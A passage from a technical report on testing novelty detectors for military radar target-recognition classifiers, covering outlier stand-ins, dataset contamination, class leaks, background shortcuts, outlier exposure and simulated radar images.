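A small amount of real data helped a great deal, and averaging helped only when those data were included. But at the chosen threshold, even the best version was only 74% accurate over mission targets and confusers together, mainly because it mistook many confusers for two of the ten mission targets. Flynn and colleagues picked that threshold from the curve of detection rates against false-alarm rates, which requires labeled confusers. A unit in the field would have to set its threshold on known data, and could do worse. Their test set consists of all real images not used in training, so it includes in-library confusers, which should be easier to reject than new ones. A tester who copies the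 design should report results for the two kinds of confuser separately.

The best way to collect clutter is to run the target-recognition system over scenes without vehicles and keep everything that reaches the classifier. Such a system usually works in three stages, as Zhou and colleagues explain. A fast prescreener picks out possible targets from a large scene, a second stage discards natural objects that resemble targets, and the classifier identifies what is left. The classifier therefore receives objects such as rocks, barn roofs and clumps of trees that passed the first two stages, and rarely an empty field.

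The standard vehicle images don't help here. *IRASNet* (2024), a paper on radar classifiers that ignore the background, notes that MSTAR and SAMPLE show vehicles only on clean ground. Its tests used a separate public collection of MSTAR clutter with rural and urban scenes, and that collection can also supply stand-ins.

### Distant data as a basic check

Distant data have nothing in common with the known classes. Rainey and colleagues tested their radar classifiers on photographs of 100 small objects and on 7,200 images of random noise, processing both in the same way as the radar images so that the classifiers could not distinguish them by file format. Such data cost almost nothing and certainly contain no tanks. They can reveal a programming error, such as a score with the wrong sign, or show that a detector fails to raise an alarm when the sensor breaks down.

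A detector that catches held-out vehicles may do worse on other outliers, even ones as strange as random noise. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers on some of the classes in a set of small photographs and used the softmax score to detect outliers. They found that pictures of house numbers were easier to detect than the held-out classes, but random noise tended to be harder.

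*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports a similar result for artificial images designed as "unit tests", some of them for problems like a camera failure. Many detectors did poorly on these supposedly easy images, especially detectors that did well on natural photographs. Failing such a basic check is a good reason to reject or repair a detector, but passing it is weak evidence that the detector will recognize new vehicles as novel. Results on distant data should therefore never be averaged with results on closer outliers.

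### Known objects among the outliers

A stand-in set is contaminated if some of its "outliers" show known objects. The detector should accept these images, but the test counts each acceptance as a miss.

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs in the outlier sets that researchers use with it. They inspected 400 random images from each set. Known objects appeared in 59.5% of the images in the Places set, 57.0% in Species, 41.6% in SSB-Hard and 25.6% in Textures. The cleanest set, which contains plants, had them in 2.5%. Some of the contamination was categorical, meaning that a whole class in the outlier set matched a known class, as "hayfield" in Places matches "hay" in ImageNet. The rest was incidental, such as a zebra in the class "striped".

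The effect on the score is easy to calculate. Let $c$ be the share of contaminated images, $d$ the detection rate on real outliers and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If the detector treats contaminated images like other known inputs, the test will show a detection rate of

$$(1-c)\,d + c\,f$$

For Species, $c$ is 57%. A perfect detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag all the real outliers, which make up 43% of the set, and 5% of the rest, for a total of 46%. Its FPR95 would therefore be 54%, and its AUROC would be 71.5% instead of 100%.

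Contamination also changes the ranking of detectors, because it penalizes better ones more. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network recognized the oranges in the background with high confidence, which counted as a miss. A weaker network misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was low enough to count as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, FPR95 improved by 33.2 percentage points for the Mahalanobis score and by 25.6 for the softmax score.

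They then built a clean set called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves, with the five likeliest ImageNet classes shown beside it as a reminder, and discarded any unclear case. They doubt software could do this, since a program that could filter out difficult known objects would already have solved the problem the set is meant to test. The older sets are still in use. OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests ImageNet detectors on both NINCO and SSB-Hard.

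Radar images are harder to check by eye than photographs, so the tester needs records of what stood where and when during the original collection. A clutter scene may include a parked truck of a known type. A simulated set may include a generic tank that closely resembles a T-72, and Inkawhich dropped the tank and bulldozer classes from one such set to avoid this ambiguity. If a random sample of 300 images contains no known vehicle, the tester can be 95% confident that known vehicles appear in at most about 1% of the set.

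### Trained classes labelled as novel

A leak occurs when the tester labels a class as novel although the classifier was trained on it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a leak found while auditing a detector for unfamiliar types of document. With memos as the outliers, the AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance. The classifier had been trained on memos, and the detector had learned what was normal from data that included them, so it correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC for memos rose to 91.1%.

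A radar laboratory could easily make the same mistake. Someone who wants a difficult outlier might pick the BTR-70 because it resembles the BTR-60 and label it "novel" in the test set, forgetting that the classifier was trained on the BTR-70.

Balachandran proposes a test that needs no retraining and uses only the features that the classifier has already computed. It combines two measurements:

- A supervised probe, which is a simple linear classifier, learns from labelled examples to tell the supposed outliers from the known data.
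- Two ordinary detectors, which see no outliers in advance, try to do the same. One uses the Mahalanobis distance and the other the distance to the nearest training examples.

The test reports a leak if the probe's AUROC is at least 95% and that of the better of the two detectors is below 65%. A classifier learns to separate each trained class from the others, which makes the probe's task easy. The detectors fail because they have learned the class as part of the normal data.

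To measure the test's error rates, Balachandran set up 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean cases with four image classifiers. The test caught 18 of the leaks (90%, 95% interval 70–97%) and cleared 31 of the clean cases (97%, 95% interval 84–99%). Both missed leaks involved the same class, cats, in two different networks. The false alarm came from a network trained on 100 narrow categories, with pictures from ten broader categories as outliers. The two sets of categories overlapped heavily, so these outliers were very hard to detect even without a leak. Because the 52 cases share only four networks, the intervals understate the uncertainty.

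The detailed results give some reason for caution. In nearly all the clean cases, the probe also scored above 95%, so the test relied mostly on the second condition to tell them from leaks, and a very difficult outlier can meet that condition as well as a leaked class can. The probe does sometimes help, as it did in a set of newsgroup posts where every detector performed near chance on a new topic (Macintosh hardware). The test cleared that topic only because the probe scored no higher than 88%. The test was also unreliable on the leak that had inspired it, detecting the memos in only two of five runs with the classifier's ordinary features.

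A second check worked better. The tester removes the suspect class from the data used to fit the detector, leaves the classifier as it is, and measures the AUROC again. In the 20 leaks, the better detector's AUROC was between 25% and 78% with the class included and between 81% and 100% without it. Comparing the two versions gave the right verdict in all 20 pairs. This check shows whether a leak exists, but to get the correct score the tester has to retrain the classifier without the class, because the existing classifier has already trained on it.

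An AUROC below 50% is a good reason to run these checks, though it does not prove a leak. Lee and Kim's score was 45%, but their list of training images shows none for the five held-out vehicles, so the low score probably has another cause. Leaks seem to be rare when the outliers come from a different dataset. Balachandran's test flagged only one of 24 common dataset pairings, and that was the difficult pair described above, so it was a false alarm. The risk comes from relabelling classes within one dataset, as class holdout does.

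Contamination and this kind of leak usually make a detector look worse than it is, but reusing training outliers in the test makes it look better. Zhang and colleagues report that in the first version of their benchmark, some outlier classes appeared in both training and test, which turned the test into ordinary classification. Their new version keeps these classes separate and reserves others for tuning a detector's settings, so that nobody tunes on the test data. With five confusers, a radar laboratory might use two to choose a detector and keep the other three for the final measurement.

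### Backgrounds that reveal the class

A held-out class can also differ from the known data in ways unrelated to the vehicle. The MSTAR teams often recorded all the images of one vehicle type on the same piece of ground, as *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes. Holding out the D7 bulldozer may therefore also hold out the ground it was recorded on, and a detector could score well by responding to the unfamiliar ground.

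*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports how heavily MSTAR classifiers rely on the background. One network trained on the background alone identified the vehicle correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten types. Another classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when researchers removed the background, almost as far as when they masked the vehicle instead (27%).

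Brightness is part of the explanation. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that the strength of the vehicle's echo relative to its background follows similar curves in the training and test images, a hint the network can use. Randomly varying this ratio reduced the influence of the background, but large networks still memorized its texture.

Two experiments can show whether a novelty detector has the same problem. In the first, the tester masks the vehicle in both the known and the held-out images and reruns the detector. If the score depended only on the vehicle, the AUROC should fall to about 50%. If it stays at 80%, the background explains much of the original result. In the second, the tester places known vehicles on unfamiliar ground, as *IRASNet* did by combining SAMPLE vehicles with rural and urban clutter. A detector that flags most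 of these images is responding to the background. It may still be useful for warning of unfamiliar terrain, but its detection rate on held-out vehicles is weak evidence that it can detect new vehicles on familiar ground.

### How many splits and seeds a comparison needs

Even with a clean set of stand-ins, chance can determine which detector ranks first. The ranking depends on which classes the tester holds out and on the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images.

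Published comparisons often average up to five runs, each with a different split. To test how reliable such averages are, Kirchheim and colleagues ran five detection methods 1,000 times on each of several sets of colour images, with a new split and seed every time. They then drew five runs per method at random, noted which method had the best average, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. ODIN usually won most often, but OpenMax and temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant to make softmax less confident, also had a substantial chance of winning. A single standard comparison could therefore have ranked any of the three first.

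They then counted how many runs were needed to show a statistically significant difference between two methods. Five or fewer runs were enough for only six pairings of methods across all the datasets, and even 1,000 were too few for some. The choice of classes explained only part of the variation between runs. In a separate experiment with handwritten digits, they kept each of five splits fixed and varied only the seed, and the AUROC still fluctuated considerably.

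A rough calculation shows what this means for a tester. Suppose that the AUROC of each of two detectors varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With five independent runs each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2}{5} + \frac{5^2}{5}} \approx 3.2$$

percentage points, so a lead of 3 points means very little. With 100 runs each, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, and the same lead would be convincing. Applying both detectors to the same trained networks usually reduces the number of runs needed, because an unlucky split or seed then tends to affect both.

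Radar sets as small as MSTAR take little compute, so many runs are practical. Lee and Kim did all their experiments on a single consumer graphics card. However, extra runs only give a more precise answer about the vehicles in the set, and every split of MSTAR uses the same ten vehicles from the 1990s.

### Current results on held-out classes

Good detectors achieve modest results on held-out classes. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compares 16 methods that work with a trained classifier and need no outliers for training. Its four tests hold out classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) and a set of handwritten digits. Gursoy and Mansard set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the outliers, then count false alarms, which is the reverse of the FPR95 used here.

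| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Digits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | 59% | 55% | 66% | 12% | 48% |
| KNN | 59% | 54% | 69% | 15% | 49% |
| TriScore | 68% | 53% | 67% | 12% | 50% |

KNN measures the distance to the nearest training examples. PRO alters each image slightly to see how low its novelty score can go, and TriScore combines three scores. To catch 95% of the inputs from held-out classes, each method would have to flag about half of the known inputs. That average is lowered by the digits, which are easy. On the photographs alone, the false-alarm rate is 60% to 63%. A radar operator could not work with that many false alarms, so a usable threshold would have to be much higher and would miss many more outliers.

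The same methods do far better on other outlier datasets. When the classifier was trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and the outliers were pictures of textures, KNN had a false-alarm rate of 23%. ViM, which combines features and logits, had a rate of 19%, the lowest of any method. On the held-out CIFAR-10 classes, ViM's rate was 82%, one of the worst results. Gursoy and Mansard compared only methods that never see an outlier before the test, so their results don't show how much a detector would gain from training on some.

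## Training on outliers and testing on different ones

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on some outliers so that it gives low confidence to outliers it has not seen. A radar laboratory might add thousands of images of ships, buildings and civilian cars to the training set of its tank classifier and train it to give them no clear label, in the hope that it will be just as unsure about a new rocket launcher. Because the laboratory uses outliers for both training and testing, it has to test on different ones from those it trained on.

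### The two-term loss

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the method its name and its usual form. A network learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. In outlier exposure, the loss has two terms:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\ln p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln p_i(x')\right]$$

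Here $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$, $y$ is the correct class and $K$ is the number of classes. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is low when the correct class gets a high probability. The second term is lowest when every class gets the same probability, $1/K$, so the target for outliers is a uniform distribution. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count.

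Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a truck logits of 4, 1 and 0, with the truck class first. The truck class gets a probability of 0.94, and the first term is 0.07. If an outlier gets the same logits, the second term is 2.40. Training might flatten the outlier's logits to 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, which lowers the second term to 1.13, close to its minimum of 1.10. With λ = 0.5, the total loss falls from 1.27 to 0.63. The flatter logits also give the outlier a higher softmax novelty score.

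The two terms conflict when an outlier looks like known data. If the classifier cannot distinguish the outliers from trucks at all, it has to give both the same probabilities. The loss is then lowest when the truck class gets a probability of $(1 + λ/3)/(1 + λ)$, which is 78% for λ = 0.5 and 67% for λ = 1. A larger λ therefore lowers the classifier's confidence on real trucks. Known vehicles left among the training outliers have the same effect, so the laboratory needs to remove them.

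Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images and 1 for text, values that barely changed the classifiers' accuracy. They usually trained a finished classifier a little longer with outliers. Including the outliers from the start worked better but took more time. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate was 35% without exposure, 9.5% with exposure at the end and 6.2% with exposure from the start.

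Another option is to add an "outlier" output and train it like any other class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for plant diseases, describes this as a rough upper bound on performance when the developer already knows the outliers. With a target novelty, the developer does not. The extra output was also less effective in the 2018 experiments, even when combined with outlier exposure.

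### Which training outliers help

The 2018 results were strong on average, but the gains depended heavily on which outliers were used for testing. The table compares the average AUROC over all test sets with the AUROC for the test set most like the known data.

| Known data | All test outliers, without → with exposure | Most similar test outliers, without → with exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 97.8% | CIFAR-100: 87.9% → 93.3% |
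| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% → 87.9% | CIFAR-10: 75.4% → 75.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% → 92.2% | Other ImageNet classes: 72.8% → 97.9% |
| Places365 (365 types of scene) | 66.5% → 90.6% | 69 other types of scene: 61.5% → 63.1% |

Exposure barely improved detection of the most similar outliers in the second and fourth rows. The gain in the third row was large, probably because the training outliers came from a bigger version of ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the test classes from it, but the remaining pictures were of much the same kind.

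However, training and test outliers do not always have to be alike. Training a house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers raised its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%. Photographs, icons and emojis are all very different from house numbers, so this task is easier than detecting a new vehicle among known ones.

The variety of training outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier detected outliers noticeably better after training with 30 outlier classes than with 10, but going beyond 50 classes made little difference. Cutting a collection of 80 million outlier images to 50,000 hardly reduced performance. If the same holds for radar images, 100 images each of 50 civilian vehicles would be more useful than 5,000 images of one truck.

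The classifier can also learn a shortcut. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of images as training outliers, the classifier memorized the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. With text, they had to make the outliers more like the known data, because otherwise the network could separate the two by superficial cues. The same could happen at a radar laboratory if its known images came from an aircraft and its training outliers from a satellite. The classifier might learn to recognize the sensor, and would then classify a new launcher recorded by the aircraft as known.

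### Adversarial exposure for radar

One way to make the training outliers harder is to alter them. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) developed a method for radar called adversarial outlier exposure in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*. Adversarial training slightly changes an image's pixels to push the classifier towards the wrong answer, which for an outlier is a confident label. The classifier then learns to be unsure about the altered image, which is harder than being unsure about the original.

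On SAMPLE's ten vehicle types, the method nearly doubled the baseline's detection performance in some important settings. It did especially well when the known training images were all simulated, which matters to a laboratory that cannot afford many radar flights.

*Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (Inkawhich, 2021) describes a follow-up method in which a deployed system collects samples from its surroundings and uses them to update the classifier. A small number of samples was enough to improve detection quickly. This could help a detector adjust to unfamiliar buildings or civilian traffic, but no samples of an adversary's hidden system are available until it appears.

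Researchers are still developing the adversarial approach. Botschen (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, alters synthetic outliers to lower their novelty scores, then trains a detector on them. This is meant to make the detector also resist deliberate attempts to make outliers look familiar, without losing accuracy on known data.

### The 2023 Air Force study

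Inkawhich later tested ordinary outlier exposure at the Air Force Research Laboratory, with only 1 to 25 labelled images of each MSTAR vehicle. He used about 100,000 unlabelled radar images from eight public collections, and about 90% showed ships. One collection covered civilian vehicles, but none of the images showed the military vehicles in MSTAR.

A network first learned general radar features from these 100,000 images by making the features of two altered copies of the same image similar and those of different images dissimilar. A small classifier then learned to identify the MSTAR vehicles from these features, with the same images as training outliers and λ = 0.5. Because the laboratory already had the images, Inkawhich describes the improvement in detection as nearly a "free lunch".

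Each run used seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicle types as known data and held out the other three as test outliers. The other test outliers were random noise, handwritten digits, and simulated vehicles on three kinds of background. The simulations imitated the MSTAR recording conditions. The table shows the average AUROC over 250 runs with 25 training images of each known vehicle type.

| Test outliers | Without exposure | With exposure |
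|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles, roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Simulated vehicles, medium background | 61.2% | 93.6% |
| Simulated vehicles, grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |

The held-out vehicles are the best stand-ins here for a new military vehicle, and they gained the least. Their AUROC rose by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 29 to 35 points for the simulated vehicles and more than 70 for noise and digits. Their higher starting AUROC does not explain the difference, because exposure closed only 13% of their gap to a perfect score, compared with 73% to 91% for the simulated vehicles. Averaging all six rows would hide this small gain, because the average rises from 51% to 93%.

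Adding images of the known vehicles helped more than adding outliers. With 10 training images of each known vehicle and no outliers, the AUROC for held-out vehicles was 70.2%. Adding the 100,000 outliers raised it to 76.2%, while adding 10 more images of each known vehicle raised it to 78.0%. Doing both raised it to 81.9%. A laboratory that wants to detect new vehicles may therefore gain more by collecting more images of its known vehicles than by adding another archive of ship images.

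Exposure did fix a serious fault. Without it, the classifier was usually more confident about noise and handwritten digits than about real military vehicles, which Inkawhich found surprising and did not explain. Exposure changed accuracy only slightly. With all ten MSTAR types as known classes, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 89.3% with 25 images of each type and rose from 59.2% to 60.5% with five.

Changing the radar's viewing angle caused a larger problem. The classifier had been trained on images taken at an elevation of 17 degrees, and the standard test uses images from 15 degrees. When Inkawhich tested it on known vehicles from 30 degrees, their scores overlapped heavily with those of held-out vehicles from the usual angle. Any threshold strict enough to catch most held-out vehicles would also flag most of the known vehicles at 30 degrees.

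Many of those false alarms would have discarded correct labels. In a separate test with four vehicle types and 25 training images of each, the classifier still named 81% of the 30-degree images correctly with exposure and 82% without it. Inkawhich showed the overlapping scores only for a classifier with exposure, so it is unclear whether exposure made the overlap worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that, on photographs, exposure harmed both accuracy and generalization to changed conditions. A tester should therefore measure how often the detector flags known vehicles at unfamiliar angles, as well as how often it detects new vehicles.

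### Separate outliers for training, tuning and scoring

A developer can use outliers to train the classifier, to tune settings such as λ and the threshold, or to measure the final detection rate. Each use needs its own outlier families. If a classifier has trained on one set of bulldozer images, its detection rate on other bulldozer images shows how well it recognizes bulldozers, but gives little evidence of how the detector will respond to a type of vehicle that was not in the training data.

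Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how misleading the easier test can be. They trained a network to separate one dataset of known images from one dataset of outliers, for example handwritten digits from pictures of clothing. The network was almost always right on new images from the same two datasets. They then tested it on known images from the same dataset but outliers from a third. Accuracy fell to an average of 68% over 308 combinations of datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

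The 68% accuracy probably overstates the network's detection rate, because only half of the test images were outliers. If the network still accepted nearly all of the known images in the other half, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

The drop was largest for the methods that could adapt most to the first outlier dataset. ODIN, which tunes only a few settings on it, did better than the other methods on larger images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. These experiments used networks and detectors that are now old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current performance. The test design is still useful because a more powerful network can also learn the difference between two datasets without learning to detect a third.

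Earlier researchers often tuned their detectors on the same kinds of outliers that they used for the final score. Hendrycks and colleagues instead made outliers for tuning by altering known images. They averaged pairs of images, cut images into 16 squares and shuffled the squares, inverted colours, and added noise. A radar laboratory could do something similar and save its real outliers for the final test. Adding speckle would be a poor choice, though, because real radar images already contain it.

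Newer benchmarks provide separate outliers for training and testing. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues took the training outliers for CIFAR from the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, and removed 203 classes related to the known data, which left 597. Another 20 classes, from Tiny ImageNet, are for tuning only, and the remaining Tiny ImageNet classes are among the test outliers. When all 1,000 ImageNet classes are the known data, the benchmark has no training outliers, because it was too hard to find images that did not overlap with the test data.

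However, training and test outliers from different classes can still share a source. The 597 training classes and the Tiny ImageNet test classes all come from ImageNet, and this affects the scores. The table compares the softmax score with outlier exposure. "Near" outliers are harder to detect, and for CIFAR they include Tiny ImageNet.

| Known data | Near outliers, softmax → exposure | Far outliers, softmax → exposure |
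|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% → 94.8% | 90.7% → 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% → 88.3% | 77.8% → 81.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% → 84.8% | 90.1% → 89.0% |

Outlier exposure had the best AUROC of any method for near outliers on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, and conclude that training outliers help mainly when the test outliers resemble them. For far outliers on CIFAR-100, G-ODIN reached 85.7% without training outliers, 4 points more than outlier exposure. The CIFAR-10 results fit the conclusion less well, because outlier exposure also improved detection of far outliers there, such as digits and textures.

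Developers of a military detector should separate the training, tuning and test outliers by source as well as by class wherever possible. A radar laboratory might train with ships and civilian vehicles, tune with clutter, and keep several military vehicles for the final score. The military vehicles are the scarcest and most relevant outliers, so they would be wasted on tuning. The laboratory should also check what data its network learned from before outlier exposure. In the Air Force study, for example, the feature network had already seen every training outlier, so those images could not have served as new outliers in the test even without exposure.

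A single split of the outlier families may happen to be easy or hard. With six families, a laboratory could train on four, tune on one and score on one, which gives 30 possible splits. Repeating the experiment over many of them would show which families are hard to detect when they are new. The laboratory could also report the detection rate on fresh images from the training families next to the rate on the scoring family. If the first is 98% and the second 60%, the classifier has mostly learned to recognize its training outliers.

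The separation also has to last throughout development. If the laboratory sees a poor final score, raises λ and tries again, it has used the scoring family for tuning. For the next score, it needs outliers that nobody has used to make a decision about the detector.

### Recent results with unlike outliers

Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from time series, which resemble the pulses and sounds that radar-warning receivers and sonar systems process. In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) used a public archive that includes heart traces, audio and motion-sensor readings. They trained on distant outliers when testing on ones close to the known data, and vice versa. Their method pushes the features of the training outliers away from those of the known data instead of using the uniform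 target.

Training on distant outliers slightly improved detection of near ones, raising the AUROC from 93.94% to 94.11% and lowering FPR95 from 12.9% to 12.6%. An AUROC gain of 0.17 percentage points would hardly justify collecting the distant outliers. Most of the detector's performance came from how it represented the known data.

*RODEO* (2025) shows that the value of a fixed outlier set depends on the known data. It compares two kinds of training outliers: ordinary ImageNet photographs and outliers adapted to each set of known images. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the two did almost equally well, with AUROCs of 87.3% for ImageNet and 87.4% for the adapted outliers. For CT scans of the head, ImageNet reached only 61.8%, while the adapted outliers reached 87.3%. For handwritten digits, the figures were 90.0% and 99.4%. The adapted outliers did slightly worse than ImageNet on a set of factory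 defects (61.5% against 64.6%).

Radar images look at least as different from everyday photographs as CT scans do, so the comparison suggests that a radar laboratory should start with radar outliers, even if it has far fewer of them than photographs. The comparison does not show how closely those outliers must resemble an undisclosed vehicle.

Training on a large set of outliers from the same source as the known data can still leave many errors. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as known data and 800 others as training outliers, then tested on several other datasets. Ordinary outlier exposure had an AUROC of 86% and an FPR95 of 69%. A new variant improved FPR95 to 64% but lowered AUROC to 81%. An FPR95 above 60% is poor whichever class counts as positive, and the choice between the two versions depends on the false-alarm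 rate the user can accept.

Other recent papers criticise the method for depending on the right outliers. *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns that exposure can bias a detector towards the types of outlier it has seen, and *BootOOD* (2025) argues that even carefully chosen outliers may not match those closest to the known classes. Both papers propose rival methods that need no real outliers, and stressing these weaknesses helps their case, but the results for held-out vehicles in the Air Force study support *BootOOD*'s argument. *AP-OOD* (2026), which offers a version trained with outliers, agrees that outliers fully representative of those in use are hard to find.

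Researchers have rarely studied the choice of training outliers on its own. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of methods for spotting unexpected objects on roads, notes that different methods train with different outliers, so it is hard to tell how much the choice affects their results. The same problem would arise if an air force compared two companies' radar novelty detectors and one company had a better archive of vehicle images. To compare the methods themselves, the air force would have to give both companies the same training outliers and withhold the scoring families from both.

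## Testing with synthetic anomalies and simulated scenarios

An archive contains only objects that somebody has recorded, so a tester who worries about a particular kind of launcher that is missing from it can make images of that launcher, in any number and from any angle. Such synthetic anomalies, also called artificial outliers, range from known images with a few altered pixels to simulated battlefields full of vehicles. Each method assumes something about what the target novelty will look like, and a tester can seldom check that assumption.

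### Altering and recombining known data

The methods that need the fewest resources start from the known data alone. *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) groups them mainly by procedure: some draw new points from a chosen distribution, some shift known points, and some mix the values of different known points.

Suppose the known data are vehicle lengths and widths, and longer vehicles are also wider. Sampling evenly from a box around the data can produce any combination of length and width within the box. Recombining pairs the length of one vehicle with the width of another, which may produce a long, narrow vehicle unlike any known type, even though its length and width are both ordinary. Shifting moves a vehicle at the edge of the data outwards, for example by making the largest tank slightly larger.

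Steinbuss and Böhm tested detectors on 11 kinds of artificial outlier and on the real outliers in 16 public datasets. The table shows the average correlation between the detectors' classifications and the true labels for some of them. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Test outliers | Assumption about the target novelty | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Every value more than three standard deviations from the mean | It is extreme in every respect | 0.68 |
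| Even sample from a box around the known data | It could be anywhere | 0.65 |
| Known points at the edge, shifted outwards | It lies just outside the known data | 0.21 |
| Values recombined from different known points | Its values are ordinary but their combination is new | 0.20 |
| Known points with small random changes | It is almost identical to something known | 0.05 |
| Genuine outliers | None | 0.21 |

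A laboratory that tested only with the box method would have reported 0.65 for detectors that scored 0.21 on genuine outliers. Scores on the shifted and recombined points were, on average, much closer to those on genuine outliers, though the match may not hold for a particular dataset. The slightly changed points may have been too close to the known data to count as outliers. Steinbuss and Böhm recommend testing with several kinds of synthetic outliers.

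These methods suit tables of measurements better than images. Drawing every pixel of a radar image at random produces noise rather than a vehicle. A tester could sample the classifier's features instead, but with many features, a uniform sample consists almost entirely of easy cases far from the known data. If most known data lie in the middle half of each feature's range, the share of the sample that falls in the middle half on every feature is 25% with two features, 0.1% with ten and practically zero with 256. Sampling features also bypasses the network that computes them. If that network gives a new launcher the same features as a known truck, the tester can discover this only by running an image of the launcher through it.

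Generative models can produce more realistic images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network makes images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, so the first learns to imitate the training data. Developers get outliers by penalizing the first network for images in regions where known data are common. The results tend to be odd versions of known vehicles, so they help only if the target novelty is also an odd version of a known vehicle.

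### From a computer model to a radar image

A physics-based simulator needs no images of the object, only a design. An analyst with a parade photograph of a launcher, or just a guess at what a rival might build, can draw a 3D model and compute roughly what a radar would record. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, describe a simulator called Salsa, developed with French defence funding. It works in five steps:

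1. The user supplies a 3D model whose surface consists of small flat facets, assigns a material to each facet, and places the model on simulated ground.
2. The user chooses the radar's height angle and the direction from which it views the vehicle.
3. The program sends out rays and follows them as they bounce between the vehicle and the ground. At the last facet that each ray hits, it computes the strength and phase of the echo.
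4. It adds up the echoes on a grid. The result, called the source image, is perfectly sharp and free of noise.
5. It applies the properties of the real radar, including its limited resolution and its electronic noise.

Simulation has become much faster. For *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) needed two weeks on two personal computers to simulate 21,600 images of the ten MSTAR vehicles, at three elevation angles and from 720 directions. Salsa makes the same number in about seven minutes on one consumer graphics card.

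Salsa's fast mode gains part of its speed by computing the echo from a single point in the middle of the radar's track, whereas a real radar combines hundreds or thousands of pulses sent along it. The simulated images therefore lack effects that build up along the track, such as gradual shadowing.

Camus and colleagues judged the realism of their simulated images by training classifiers on them and testing the classifiers on measured MSTAR images. Accuracy fell from 85% with one ray per square centimetre to 42% with one ray per 1,000 square centimetres. It also varied with how the ground was simulated, from 78% without echoes that bounce between vehicle and ground, to 79% with perfectly flat ground, and 82% to 86% with rough ground.

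To simulate a hypothesised launcher, the tester has to guess its shape, its materials and the position of every hatch. It would be sensible to simulate several designs and treat each as a separate outlier family. The test then relies on the real launcher resembling at least one of them.

### The gap between simulated and measured images

The paired images in SAMPLE show how large the gap between simulated and measured data can be even in favourable conditions. The public part has 1,345 pairs, all within a 70-degree range of directions. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes simulations based on detailed models of the actual MSTAR vehicles, with doors, hatches and equipment adjusted to match photographs and notes from the original flights. The radar's wavelength is about 3 centimetres, so even small parts affect the echo.

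The ground received less attention. The simulated ground is flat, statistically rough and empty, while the real ground had rocks, plants and changes in soil. According to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), this causes noticeable differences in speckle and background brightness. Real vehicles also have dents and dirt that a computer model leaves out.

The SAMPLE paper trained a network on the measured images and compared its features for measured and simulated images. For most vehicles, the features of the simulated images were close to those of the measured images but somewhat separate from them. A classifier may still label the simulated images correctly, but a novelty detector that measures distance in feature space is designed to detect this kind of separation.

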